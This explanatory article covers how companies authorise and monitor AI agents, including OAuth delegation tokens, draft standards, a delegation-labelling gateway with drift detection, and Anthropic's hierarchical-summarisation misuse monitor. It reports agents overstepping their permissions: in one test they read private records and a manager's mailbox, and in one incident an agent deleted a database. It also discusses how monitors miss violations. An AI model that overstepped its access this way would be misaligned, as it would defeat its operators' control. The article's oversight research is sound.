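After someone signs in to an online service, a login server usually issues an access token, a string of characters that their software attaches to each later request. A typical token permits certain actions until it expires, and it works for whoever holds it. OAuth 2.0, the main standard for this, lets a person give one program limited access to their data in another without sharing their password. For example, they can let a calendar app read their flight bookings from an airline.

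People who set up agents often skip this step and give the agent their own password or a permanent key. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common. Permanent keys tend to allow everything a service offers, and people leave them in configuration files and logs where others can find them. An agent that runs under an employee's account on her computer also acts as her, with all her permissions.

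Enterprise Security Tech reports on government guidance that recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited permissions.

### Impersonation and delegation

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person.

With impersonation, the agent receives a token that names only the person, so a service that receives it can't distinguish the two. Somebody on the company's identity team may know that an agent is involved, but the standard doesn't require anyone to. The token can still limit what the agent does and for how long, so impersonation isn't necessarily reckless.

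With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both the person and the agent. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, under which an analyst who asks an agent for a summary has delegated the task even if the agent then impersonates her.

Suppose the first analyst's agent needs to read her department's contracts. Its delegation token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
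  "aud":   "contract-store",
  "sub":   "first-analyst",
  "act":   { "sub": "sales-agent" },
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "exp":   1772535600
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the analyst, whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The scope lets the agent read contracts but not change or delete them. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, and the expiry time in seconds from the start of 1970, which here is 11:00 UTC on 3 March 2026. An impersonation token could be identical but without the `act` line.

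### From issue to revocation

To obtain this token, the agent's software sends the login server two others, one representing the analyst and one representing the agent, and requests access to the contract store. The server checks both tokens. The analyst's token may include a field called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for her, and the server can use that field to decide whether this agent may act for her. If the checks pass, the server returns the new token in exchange.

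If the request contains only the analyst's token, the server can't issue a delegation token. Even when the request also contains the agent's token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. A company could therefore buy software that complies with RFC 8693 and still get logs that name only the employee.

The agent attaches the new token to each request to the contract store. The store checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers reading, and can then record both names. The standard doesn't cover logging, so the company has to make sure the store's log has a field for the second name.

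Suppose the sales agent asks a spreadsheet agent to collect the prices. The spreadsheet agent can exchange the token it receives for a new one. The analyst remains the subject, the spreadsheet agent becomes the actor, and the sales agent appears inside the `act` field as an earlier actor. An investigator can read the whole chain, but a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow access. The new token may have a narrower scope than the old one, but the standard doesn't require this.

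When one agent delegates to another, RFC 8693 records the names of those involved, but it doesn't ensure that the second agent gets no more authority than its part of the job needs. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, overstates the problem when it describes delegation through several agents as "completely unaddressed".

Revocation is also weak because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the analyst's token at 10:30, her agent's token may keep working until 11:00. Jones and colleagues leave passing on the cancellation to each implementation.

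Short token lifetimes limit how much an agent can do after its access is cancelled. The sample tokens in the standard last from one minute to an hour. An agent that reads 400 contracts an hour could open about seven more after a cancellation if its token had a minute left, and 400 more if it had an hour.

Agents that run overnight or on a schedule need a way to renew their access while the employee is away. OAuth provides a refresh token, which the agent's software can exchange for new access tokens. The refresh token can outlast the employee's session, so someone has to cancel it when she leaves. Otherwise her agent may keep running, as the one in Rob Juncker's OneDrive story did.

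### A signed grant of authority

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding more information about the agent and the task. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets a service confirm who has signed in. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person and is the same as in an ordinary login.
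- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, until when, and how to revoke the permission. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for reporting what the agent does.

The person signs the delegation token cryptographically. In RFC 8693, by contrast, the login server issues the token naming both parties, and may do so without asking her about that particular task. A signature would make it harder for an employee to deny authorising an agent, although it wouldn't prove that she read the terms.

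South and colleagues also consider how an ordinary user could set narrow limits. They distinguish the task an agent may do, such as drafting a financial report, from the resources it may use, such as a particular folder. Conventional software can reliably enforce resource limits because it can list the resources. Task limits usually have to be written in ordinary language, which is open to interpretation. South and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing resource limits first and treating task descriptions as guidance.

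In their example, a user writes that an agent may read and change the folders for "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal policy that lists the permitted folders and blocks one called "financials2023". The user then checks the policy and approves it.

The paper presents a design and leaves testing the translation step to future work. It acknowledges that users may miss translation errors, especially in long policies, and that attackers might trick the model into granting too much access. An outside service also has to enforce the limits it receives. The design reduces privacy because the company that verifies the logins can see which services each person's agents use.

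### What is standard and what is still a draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has approved and published RFC 8693, though its formal status is "Proposed Standard". OAuth 2.1, an update to the basic OAuth framework, was still a working-group draft in Potaroo's 2026 list, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls for agents to act under explicitly delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. It finds that existing standards work well when an agent stays within one company's systems and the user is present, but may fall short when an agent works across companies, runs unattended for long periods or serves several people at once. Tobin South led both this paper and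 the three-token proposal, so their agreement is not independent support.

Monitoring has to account for agents that serve several people. If fifty salespeople each send requests to a shared agent, the agent can use a different token for each person. But an agent that answers a group chat may be working for everyone in it, and they may have different permissions. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent working for several people at once.

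NIST's work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, consists mostly of questions, such as how to link an agent's identity to a person's, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November.

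NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" means super intelligence), NCCoE still asks for feedback and describes a demonstration project only as a possibility.

The NIST blog post argues that companies needn't wait, because they can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow scopes for particular services. That is probably right for a company that controls all the systems involved. For others, the difficulty is that existing standards don't give a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or to show what type of entity the actor is (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*). If two services record the agent differently, an investigator has to work out whether both entries refer to the same one.

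McGuinness's document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expires after six months unless somebody updates it. Several others cover similar ground:

- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. Kasselman and colleagues include employees of Amazon's cloud business, Ping Identity and OpenAI.
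- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents.
- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, uses RFC 8693 to narrow an agent's authority when it exchanges tokens.
- Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a way for agents to obtain a user's authorisation to act on their behalf.

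An IETF working group has adopted the first of these drafts. Adoption commits the group to developing the text, but the group hasn't approved it as a standard.

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693) | Approved standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | Working-group draft |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group, which has replaced it with its own draft |
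| McGuinness, Xue and Kumar | Individual drafts |
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | Individual draft, expired in February |
| South and colleagues | Research proposal |
| South, for the OpenID Foundation | Recommendations |
| Booth and colleagues | Concept paper for public comment |

### The two analysts' tokens

Suppose the analysts' employer issues delegation tokens for its contract store. The store's records can then show which analyst delegated to which agent, that the agent could only read contracts, and when its authority ended. The employer can separate the agent's 400 file openings from those people made by hand, without inferring the difference from keyboard activity. It can also keep separate behavioural baselines for the analysts and their agents.

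Narrow scopes are most useful against careless delegation. A read-only token would not have let the PocketOS agent delete its company's database. But NIST warns that an agent with strict limits may still find and use a more powerful credential that somebody left unprotected.

The two analysts' tokens differ only in the name of the subject, so they can't be used to tell the analysts' purposes apart. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to distinguish clearly between human intent and agent execution. The actor field identifies the agent that carried out the work, but nothing in the token shows why the analyst wanted it done. South and colleagues suggest a summary of the goal, but this would record only what the second analyst chose to write, presumably "renewals". If she has two tasks running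 through the same agent, their tokens may also contain the same two names, so connecting each action to the right grant requires another label.

A company can still use scopes to stop the task before it starts. The example token is too broad for this, because `contracts.read` covers all 400 contracts. NIST mentions a newer format, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions, so a token might cover only the customers assigned to that analyst. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each request against an individual limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential. With a total limit of 100 contracts a day, neither analyst's agent could read all 400 without further approval.

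If the requests go to the analysts' manager, she may be able to tell them apart because she assigned renewals only to the first analyst. If she had assigned renewals to both, she would probably approve both requests, and the second analyst would get the prices with the manager's permission.

The manager also has to decide whether an analyst who may open any contract should have all 400 prices in one table. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can determine the sensitivity of data an agent has combined and whether the user may see the result, but they don't propose an answer.

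These controls work only where a service requires a token. If the contracts are on an analyst's laptop, a program running under her account can usually open them without one. South adds that agents bypass the usual token-based controls when they operate a browser or screen directly. A company that relies on delegation tokens would therefore still need to monitor employees' computers.

### Approval out of habit

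The main objection to narrow scopes is that people will approve anything that lets them get on with their work. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and to start approving them reflexively. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password keeps sending the owner login requests until she approves one. An agent that keeps interrupting people could get them into the same habit, and their approvals would then be poor evidence of consent.

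To reduce the number of approval prompts, South and colleagues would let fixed policies decide routine cases and prompt the user only for rare or sensitive ones. South argues that a company's administrators can set these policies centrally so that employees don't have to approve each tool. NIST describes another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole task.

But asking for approval less often usually means granting more access in advance. A policy that lets analysts' agents read any contract would avoid approval prompts, but it would allow the second analyst's task too. South acknowledges that approving a flexible agent's work in advance conflicts with giving it only the access it needs. Approving a plan has a similar weakness, because both analysts' plans would be to read 400 contracts and write a summary.

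Prompts to the employee also do little to stop deliberate misuse, however carefully she reads them. OAuth's consent screen is designed for people protecting their own data from an app. But the contracts belong to the company, and the second analyst would willingly approve her agent's access to them. SpruceID, which sells digital-identity software, suggests sending requests that exceed an agent's permissions to a human approver or another authorised agent. For large requests, the approver should be someone other than the person who made them. An approving agent wouldn't get tired, but it would need a record of assigned work to check requests against.

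*AI Identity* argues that human approval can't keep up with agents at all, and criticizes a standard way of sending approval requests to a person's device, which the OpenID Foundation's paper relies on. Whether this objection holds depends on how many requests there are. Suppose each of the 50,000 daily tasks in the earlier example produced five prompts, and each prompt took 20 seconds to read. Staff would spend nearly 1,400 hours a day reading them. If only the 1% of tasks that exceeded a limit went to a manager, and each took three minutes to review, the company's managers would spend a combined 25 hours a day on them. These figures are invented, but they suggest that human approval is practical for a few large requests but not for every step.

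Managers can develop the habit too, particularly if nearly every request they receive is legitimate. A company can test for this by occasionally sending them requests for work that nobody assigned and counting how many they approve. If managers approve most of these requests, the company shouldn't rely on approval to stop the second analyst.

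## A gateway that labels every action with its delegation

If an analyst gives the same agent two tasks, a token that names her and the agent can't show which task an action belonged to. Suppose she has asked the agent to summarise contracts and to draft a customer newsletter. An investigator who sees in the log that the agent opened a confidential price list may want to know whether the prices could have ended up in the newsletter. Mishra and Sharad propose giving each delegation its own identifier and attaching it to every action the agent takes under that delegation.

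Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for collecting and searching logs. Splunk also sells a product for monitoring AI agents, so it has an interest in persuading companies that their current records of agents are inadequate. The paper, from June 2026, is a preprint that names no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. That matters little for the central proof, which is short enough to check by hand, but more for the experiments.

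### Why ordinary logs leave the question open

Let *E* be the set of events in a log, where an event is a single action such as opening a file, and let *D* be the set of delegations. *R* is the set of pairs (*d*, *e*) in which the agent carried out event *e* under delegation *d*. An investigator wants to know *R*, but the log contains only *E*, some details of each event, such as the time, account, action, file and result, and sometimes traces, which are labels that connect an operation to the others it set off.

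In the paper's main example, an agent works on two delegations at once and leaves six events across Google Drive, Slack (a chat service), and Confluence (a tool for shared documents).

| Event | What the agent did | Trace | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| 2 | Read Slack messages | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
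| 3 | Read another Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |
| 4 | Read a Confluence page | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
| 5 | Posted in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 6 | Wrote a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |

The log would be the same under either assignment, but the two would mean very different things to an investigator. If event 1 was the opening of the price list, under assignment 1 the same task later wrote a file in Drive, while under assignment 2 it posted a message in Slack.

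Only assignment 1 comes from the paper. Mishra and Sharad's alternative groups the events by tool instead of by trace, but this gives the same assignment, because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A. The slip doesn't affect their proof, which works for any log with at least two events and two delegations. Assigning some but not all of the events to delegation 1, and the rest to delegation 2, gives one version of *R*. Doing the same with a different set of events gives another version, but the log is identical, so no method that uses only the log can always find the right one. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 ways to divide *n* events between two delegations so that each gets at least one, which comes to 62 for six events.

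Traces don't show which delegation an action belongs to, because they record which operation caused which, not whose authority the agent was using. One delegation can leave many separate traces if the agent reads files in parallel, retries after a failure or hands part of the job to another agent. In another example from the paper, an agent leaves five events across two tools, and each event has its own trace. Grouping the events by time suggests one task, grouping by tool suggests two, and grouping by trace suggests five.

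The result applies only to logs that contain no information about delegations, and it shows only that nobody can recover that information from them with certainty. An investigator can often still make a good guess. If an agent reads 400 contracts and then writes a file called "contract summary", those events very probably belong together, and if the analyst had only one task running, all the agent's events belong to it. A guess may be enough to start an inquiry, but an employer needs better evidence to dismiss somebody. Some logs already contain part of the missing information. Copilot's audit entries list files under the request that led to them, and Cowork's event stream labels each event with the prompt behind it. But each of these covers only one company's product, and a task that also uses other services may leave records there without this information.

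### What the gateway records

A gateway is a layer of software that every request from an agent to its tools passes through. Companies may already have one, since *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven existing gateways for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The basic function of these gateways is to give an agent a single connection to many tools.

Mishra and Sharad's gateway issues an identifier when a principal delegates a task, and ties it to the principal's authenticated account and the time. It then attaches the identifier to each tool call and writes a record of the call. A simplified record might look like this:

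```
{
  "time":                 "2026-03-03T10:42:00Z",
  "delegation_id":        "del-52",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del-51",
  "principal":            "first-analyst",
  "agent":                "spreadsheet-agent",
  "tool":                 "contract-store",
  "action":               "read",
  "resource":             "contract-0117",
  "sensitivity":          "confidential"
}
```

The parent field links a sub-agent's delegation to the one it came from. Suppose the first analyst's request is delegation 51, and her sales agent has passed half the contracts to a spreadsheet agent. The spreadsheet agent works under delegation 52, whose parent is 51. An investigator who asks for delegation 51 and all its descendants gets the work of both agents, even if they ran on different systems and share no trace.

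The action field uses a small common vocabulary because tools have different names for the same operation. One service may call an operation "download" and another "readFile", and the gateway records both as "read". It records creating a link to a file or adding someone to a shared folder as "share". The other two basic verbs are "write" and "invoke", which covers starting an operation such as a scheduled job. A company can add more verbs, such as "delete", which it would want for a case like the PocketOS database.

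When a call arrives without a delegation identifier, the gateway still records it but marks the delegation as unknown. If the field were blank, an investigator couldn't tell whether nobody had delegated the action or the information had gone missing.

A company can use these records to work out the access footprint of a delegation, which is everything the agent and its sub-agents read, changed or shared under it, across all systems. For the first analyst's request, the footprint would be 400 contracts read, one summary written and nothing shared. None of this requires the gateway to read her prompt or the contents of the files.

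However, the paper's list of required fields is too short for this purpose. The seven required fields are the time, an event number, the delegation, the principal, the agent, the tool and the action. The file and the parent delegation are optional. A company that recorded only the required fields would know that a task involved 400 reads in the contract store, but not which contracts were read, and it couldn't connect a sub-agent's work to the original request.

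### Getting the right label onto each action

The design depends on the gateway being able to match each call to its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of places to put such controls, describes a trade-off: a control close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a rule, while one close to the data has more power but may receive only a valid credential and a request. The review places gateways nearer the data and warns that they may lack information about the task.

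When one analyst has two tasks running, the agent's software therefore has to send the right identifier with each call. In Mishra and Sharad's design, the gateway issues or validates every identifier, treats anything else the agent adds as an unverified note, and can raise an alarm if one identifier appears with two different people. But that alarm wouldn't go off if the software mixed up two tasks belonging to the same analyst, because both identifiers would be valid and hers. An ordinary bug could then bring back the uncertainty the labels are meant to remove. A company could reduce the risk by giving each task its own session with the gateway, so the label depends on the session and not on what the agent sends.

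A lender has tried something similar. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identities of people applying for a credit product in the United States, where lenders must give accurate reasons for rejecting an applicant. At first, the system logged each tool call but not the application it was for, so auditors couldn't reliably trace a rejected application to the documents and checks behind the decision. The developers then attached the case number to every tool call. According to the paper, the lender's internal auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case from its number alone.

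This is encouraging evidence that labels can work outside a simulation, though it comes from the developers themselves, who don't state how many cases the auditors tried. Every tool had to accept and pass on the case number, so the developers had to update the tools that couldn't. That is feasible for a lender with one system, but a company whose staff use dozens of outside services can't rewrite them all. A gateway avoids some of this work because it can keep its own record even if the tool behind it ignores the label.

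The lender's design also numbers the events within each case, so a lost record leaves a gap in the sequence. Mishra and Sharad's list of fields has no such number, though one would be easy to add. It wouldn't reveal calls that never passed through the gateway, because those calls wouldn't be numbered.

### A sales summary that spreads to pay data

Labelled records can also show when a task grows beyond its apparent purpose. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to summarise the company's fourth-quarter sales, and the agent takes four steps.

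| Step | What the agent does | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the sales spreadsheet | Part of the baseline |
| 2 | Searches the customer database | Part of the baseline |
| 3 | Reads a table of employees' pay | A new kind of data, probably more sensitive |
| 4 | Shares a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel | The first time the task shares anything |

Ordinary logs would record these actions as unrelated entries in several systems, and each might look normal. A shared identifier links them into a single history, which shows that a sales task went on to involve pay data and then publishing something.

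Mishra and Sharad sketch an automatic check for this, which they call drift detection. It describes each action by the kind of tool, the verb, the kind of data and the sensitivity label. The task's envelope is the set of all combinations of these properties seen so far. The check flags the delegation if a combination added to the envelope since the early steps is serious enough and nobody has recorded an approval for the wider access.

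If the first two steps form the baseline, the pay table and the Slack post are both new, and neither has an approval. Whether the check flags them depends on what the company counts as serious. The paper's two examples are sharing something outside the company and writing to sensitive data, and on a strict reading the agent does neither. The company would have to also count reading more sensitive data, or a first share inside the company, as serious. The four properties don't include whether a share goes outside the company, so a working version would need that as a fifth.

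Adding every first share would cause many false alarms. Mishra and Sharad also describe a proper task, in which an agent reads a sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, writes a memo and shares it with the finance team's channel. That task also ends with its first share. If a fifth of a company's 50,000 daily tasks ended this way without a recorded approval, the check would raise about 10,000 alerts a day. The check would have to account for who can read the channel, and it would need reliable labels on the data. If nobody had marked the pay table as sensitive, step 3 might look much like step 1.

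The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the check. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a different monitor, which judged each of an agent's steps with a few recent steps as context. It caught only 57.9% of violations and had a false-alarm rate of 47.1%, which at 50,000 tasks a day would mean more than 23,000 false alarms daily. Mishra and Sharad's check works differently and may do much better, but its error rates still need to be measured.

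Tests of agents suggest a problem with taking the baseline from early steps. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a legitimate way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no permission to take. In one, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email went through private customer records and searched a manager's mailbox. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although no attacker was involved and, for most of the tasks, at least one run had finished without overstepping. The most common fault was collecting too much data early on. A check that takes its baseline from early steps could treat that excess as normal and never flag it.

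Cao and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt the agents, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But they are a good reason not to blame the principal for a drift alert. In the sales example, the footprint would be the same whether the person wanted the pay data, the agent added it on its own, or a planted instruction caused it. Mishra and Sharad say that the alert doesn't identify the cause.

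A manager might also change the task after reading the first draft and ask the agent to compare sales with pay, which would make step 3 legitimate. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which proposes another monitor for long tasks, treats such a change as a new delegation with a fresh baseline, so that the monitor doesn't flag it as drift. That seems right, but it makes the check less useful against deliberate misuse, because the person who asks for the pay data also supplies the justification for reading it.

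### The simulation

To measure how badly ordinary logs perform, Mishra and Sharad simulated an organisation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Between 10% and 40% of the users had at least two delegations running at once. The simulated agents followed three workflows:

- In parallel reading, an agent reads from several tools at the same time and then combines the results.
- In the sub-agent workflow, an agent starts other agents and passes authority to them.
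- In the retry workflow, an agent fails, backtracks and tries again.

Mishra and Sharad then tested three methods of sorting the events into delegations without identifiers. The first grouped events by trace. The second grouped events that happened close together, using windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, and the paper reports the results for whichever window did best. The third combined traces with time, user, agent and tool, and they regard this hybrid as the closest to what security teams do now.

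They report two measures. Ambiguity is the number of different groupings that fit the log, so 1 is ideal. These are the medians:

| Workflow | Traces | Time window | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel reading | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Sub-agents | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Retries | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method correctly assigns to it. The figures in brackets are the 5th percentile, which shows how the method did on its hardest delegations.

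| Workflow | Traces | Time window | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel reading | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Sub-agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

With the gateway, ambiguity is 1 and recall is 100% for every event that passes through it. These results follow from the setup, because the gateway writes the delegation on each event and the simulation uses those same labels as the correct answers. Mishra and Sharad say this, and present the experiment as a test of the other methods.

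### What the tables support

The clearest finding is that traces alone are a poor way to identify a delegation's events. A typical delegation left 35 separate groups of connected events in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow. A method that treats each trace as a task finds only a small part of such a delegation, which explains the recall of 6% and 4%.

The rest is harder to interpret, partly because the paper's text contradicts its tables. The text attributes the 10,856 groupings in the sub-agent workflow to traces, but the table lists that figure for the time window. The table is more likely to be right, because each delegation in that workflow left a single connected trace, so grouping by trace should work well. The text also reports that the hybrid's recall fell to 79% on its hardest delegations, but the table lists 79% for the time window and 100% for the hybrid.

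The second discrepancy affects the paper's argument. If the table is correct, the method closest to current practice found every event from even the hardest delegations in all three workflows, so security teams would seem to have little need for a gateway.

But a method can easily maximise recall by lumping tasks together. Suppose an analyst runs five tasks in the same half hour, with 20 events each, and a method puts all 100 events into one group. The group contains every event of every task, so recall is 100%, but precision, the share of events in the group that belong to the task in question, is only 20%. An investigator who relied on this group would attribute the newsletter task's actions to the contract summary. The paper doesn't report precision, so readers can't tell how much of the hybrid's perfect recall comes from lumping.

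The ambiguity figures don't fill this gap. By definition, ambiguity depends only on the log, so all three methods should have the same value, but the table gives a different value for each. The values are also far too small. The proof shows that every grouping fits the log, and even 20 events, the fewest in any simulated delegation, can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. A value of 1 for traces would mean that only one grouping fits the log, contrary to the proof. Mishra and Sharad must have counted something narrower than their definition describes, so the difference between 169 and 107,718 groupings has no clear meaning.

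The sub-agent workflow was meant to test whether records stay connected when work passes between agents on different systems, but it did not, because each delegation left one connected trace. The experiment has no case where traces break at each handover, which is where parent links would be most useful.

### What it costs

A separate, smaller test ran each workflow 50 times with real tool calls, producing about 70,000 events. The labels added 247 bytes to each record, making it 72% larger, and delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Mishra and Sharad expect both the added data and the delay to increase in a large organisation. Over the range of activity in their simulation, the labels would add between 1 and 247 gigabytes of data a day.

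The paper also counts the steps an analyst needs to write a query. Without identifiers, an analyst who wants to find everything one task did across several systems must combine the logs, match up account names and file types, guess which events belong together and remove duplicates from retries. The text says such queries take 6 to 14 steps, though the lowest figure in the table is 5. With the gateway they take 1 to 3, because the analyst mostly just filters on the delegation identifier.

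Both kinds of query took about as long to run, so any saving is in people's time. That saving is plausible, but Mishra and Sharad counted the steps themselves and didn't time any investigators. A trial that gave investigators the same case with or without the labels would be better evidence, and could also show how often each group reached the wrong answer.

### Actions that don't pass through the gateway

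Perfect recall applies only to events the gateway covers. The simulation sends each tool call through the gateway with 80% probability, so the gateway would miss a fifth of an agent's calls on average. If each call were missed independently, a task with 20 calls would have a complete record only about 1% of the time (0.8<sup>20</sup>).

In a real company, the gaps would probably depend on which services are connected to the gateway. It would record nearly all calls to those services and none to the rest. This is easier to handle, because the company can list the unconnected services and treat them as unknown, but a whole branch of a task can be missing. As with Cowork's transcripts, a program that opens 400 files on the analyst's laptop might leave only one entry, here an "invoke". *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that missing and detached logs are normal in systems that involve several parties,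 so companies should expect such gaps.

Mishra and Sharad suggest that if a tool on the company's list leaves no gateway records during a task, somebody may have used it without going through the gateway. This is weak evidence on its own, because most tasks don't use most tools. It becomes stronger if the company blocks every other route from its agents to the tool, since any activity in the tool's own log without a matching gateway record would then need an explanation. The paper leaves that blocking to the company, because its gateway records actions but doesn't prevent them.

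### The two analysts' footprints

If both analysts' agents work through the gateway, each request gets its own identifier, but both leave the same footprint of 400 contracts read, one summary written, and nothing shared. The drift check has nothing to flag in either case, since even the second analyst's agent does exactly what she asked and stays on the subject of contracts. Mishra and Sharad concede that their design attributes actions to a delegation and does not infer anyone's intent, which is why it treats the two analysts alike here.

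The labels are more useful to the first analyst. If prices leak and she was also running a newsletter task that morning, her employer can see that the contract task shared nothing and the newsletter task never opened the contracts. Without identifiers, both tasks' actions would appear together under her name, and she might be unable to show which task did what.

Suppose the second analyst later asks her agent to send the summary to a private address. That creates a new delegation, which involves only one file read and one file shared. An investigator who looks at either delegation alone will miss the connection. If the company fills in the optional field for the file, the records will show that the summary was written under one delegation and shared under another with the same principal. A monitor should add up activity by person and by file as well as by delegation.

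The gateway also doesn't keep the request, so an investigator has to find it in the agent's records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, found that the session history can often link a tool call back to the message that led to it. The study sorts actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, those the agent began by itself, and those that can't be classified. In the sales example, the session history could show whether the person had asked for the pay data.

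A label could be more useful if it included something like the lender's case numbers. A delegation identifier only links an action to a request, which anyone with access to the agent can make, while a case number links the action to an application that the lender had a reason to examine. If the analysts' employer required an assignment number for any request that covered hundreds of contracts, software could compare the request with the assigned work before the agent opened a file, without waiting for a manager. The rule would be practical only for large requests, because a lot of office work has no assignment number.

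## Anthropic: finding misuse across many delegated tasks

A gateway covers one employer's agents. The company that runs the model receives instructions from many employers and can look for patterns that none of them could see alone, but it knows little about their staff, file permissions or assignments. If both analysts' agents run on Claude, Anthropic receives the same request and nearly the same contract text from each, and has no record of which analyst's manager assigned the renewals. It can look for breaches of its own rules, such as fraud, spam and hacking, some of which it can detect only by examining many requests together.

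### Harm that appears only in the total

Someone might ask Claude to write a short review of the Harbour Hotel from the point of view of a family who enjoyed their stay. People often want help with reviews, so there is no reason to object. But if the same account makes 300 such requests for the hotel in a week, each for a different family, it is almost certainly producing fake reviews.

A conventional monitor could miss this. A classifier, which is a program trained to recognise particular harms, scores each request, and the monitor then combines the scores for each account. If every review request scores 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over 300 requests is 0.02, the same as for someone who asked for one honest review. The scores don't show that all 300 requests are about the same hotel, which is what suggests misuse.

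Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the company's solution.

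### Summaries of summaries

The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary a few hundred. It covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the kinds of activity and their possible harms, with references to representative interactions.
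3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples, so that the most worrying reports reach a person.
4. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the interactions it refers to and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

In the hotel example, the first step would produce 300 short notes that mention the same hotel, and the second would put them side by side. The random sample in the last step is a useful precaution because the model chooses which interactions to cite, and a reviewer who read only those might see just the evidence that supports its conclusion.

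The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that isn't on its list. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, for example, which the list did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained on specific harms is less likely to detect a new one.

To test the first step, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues don't state how many summaries the staff checked. The figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

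The figures also don't show how much misuse the system catches. Anthropic measured this by comparing the system's harm ratings with reviewers' judgments, but it published no numbers and described the account reports only as highly reliable. With a 4% error rate, about 12 of the 300 hotel request summaries would be unreliable, but the other 288 would still show the pattern. Errors matter more if only one request in 300 is harmful, because the summary of that request could be wrong or the model could leave the request out of the account report. The method is therefore probably better at finding repeated misuse than a single serious act.

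By February 2025, apart from known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

An earlier Anthropic system, presented in *Clio* (2024), looks for patterns across many users without trying to identify any of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, outlines how the system works. A model describes each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar descriptions. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a second model checks the summaries of the remaining groups for personal information. Clio could show that many people want help with hotel reviews, but it might discard a group in which all the requests came from one account. Anthropic uses Clio for broad trends together with hierarchical summarisation for individual accounts.

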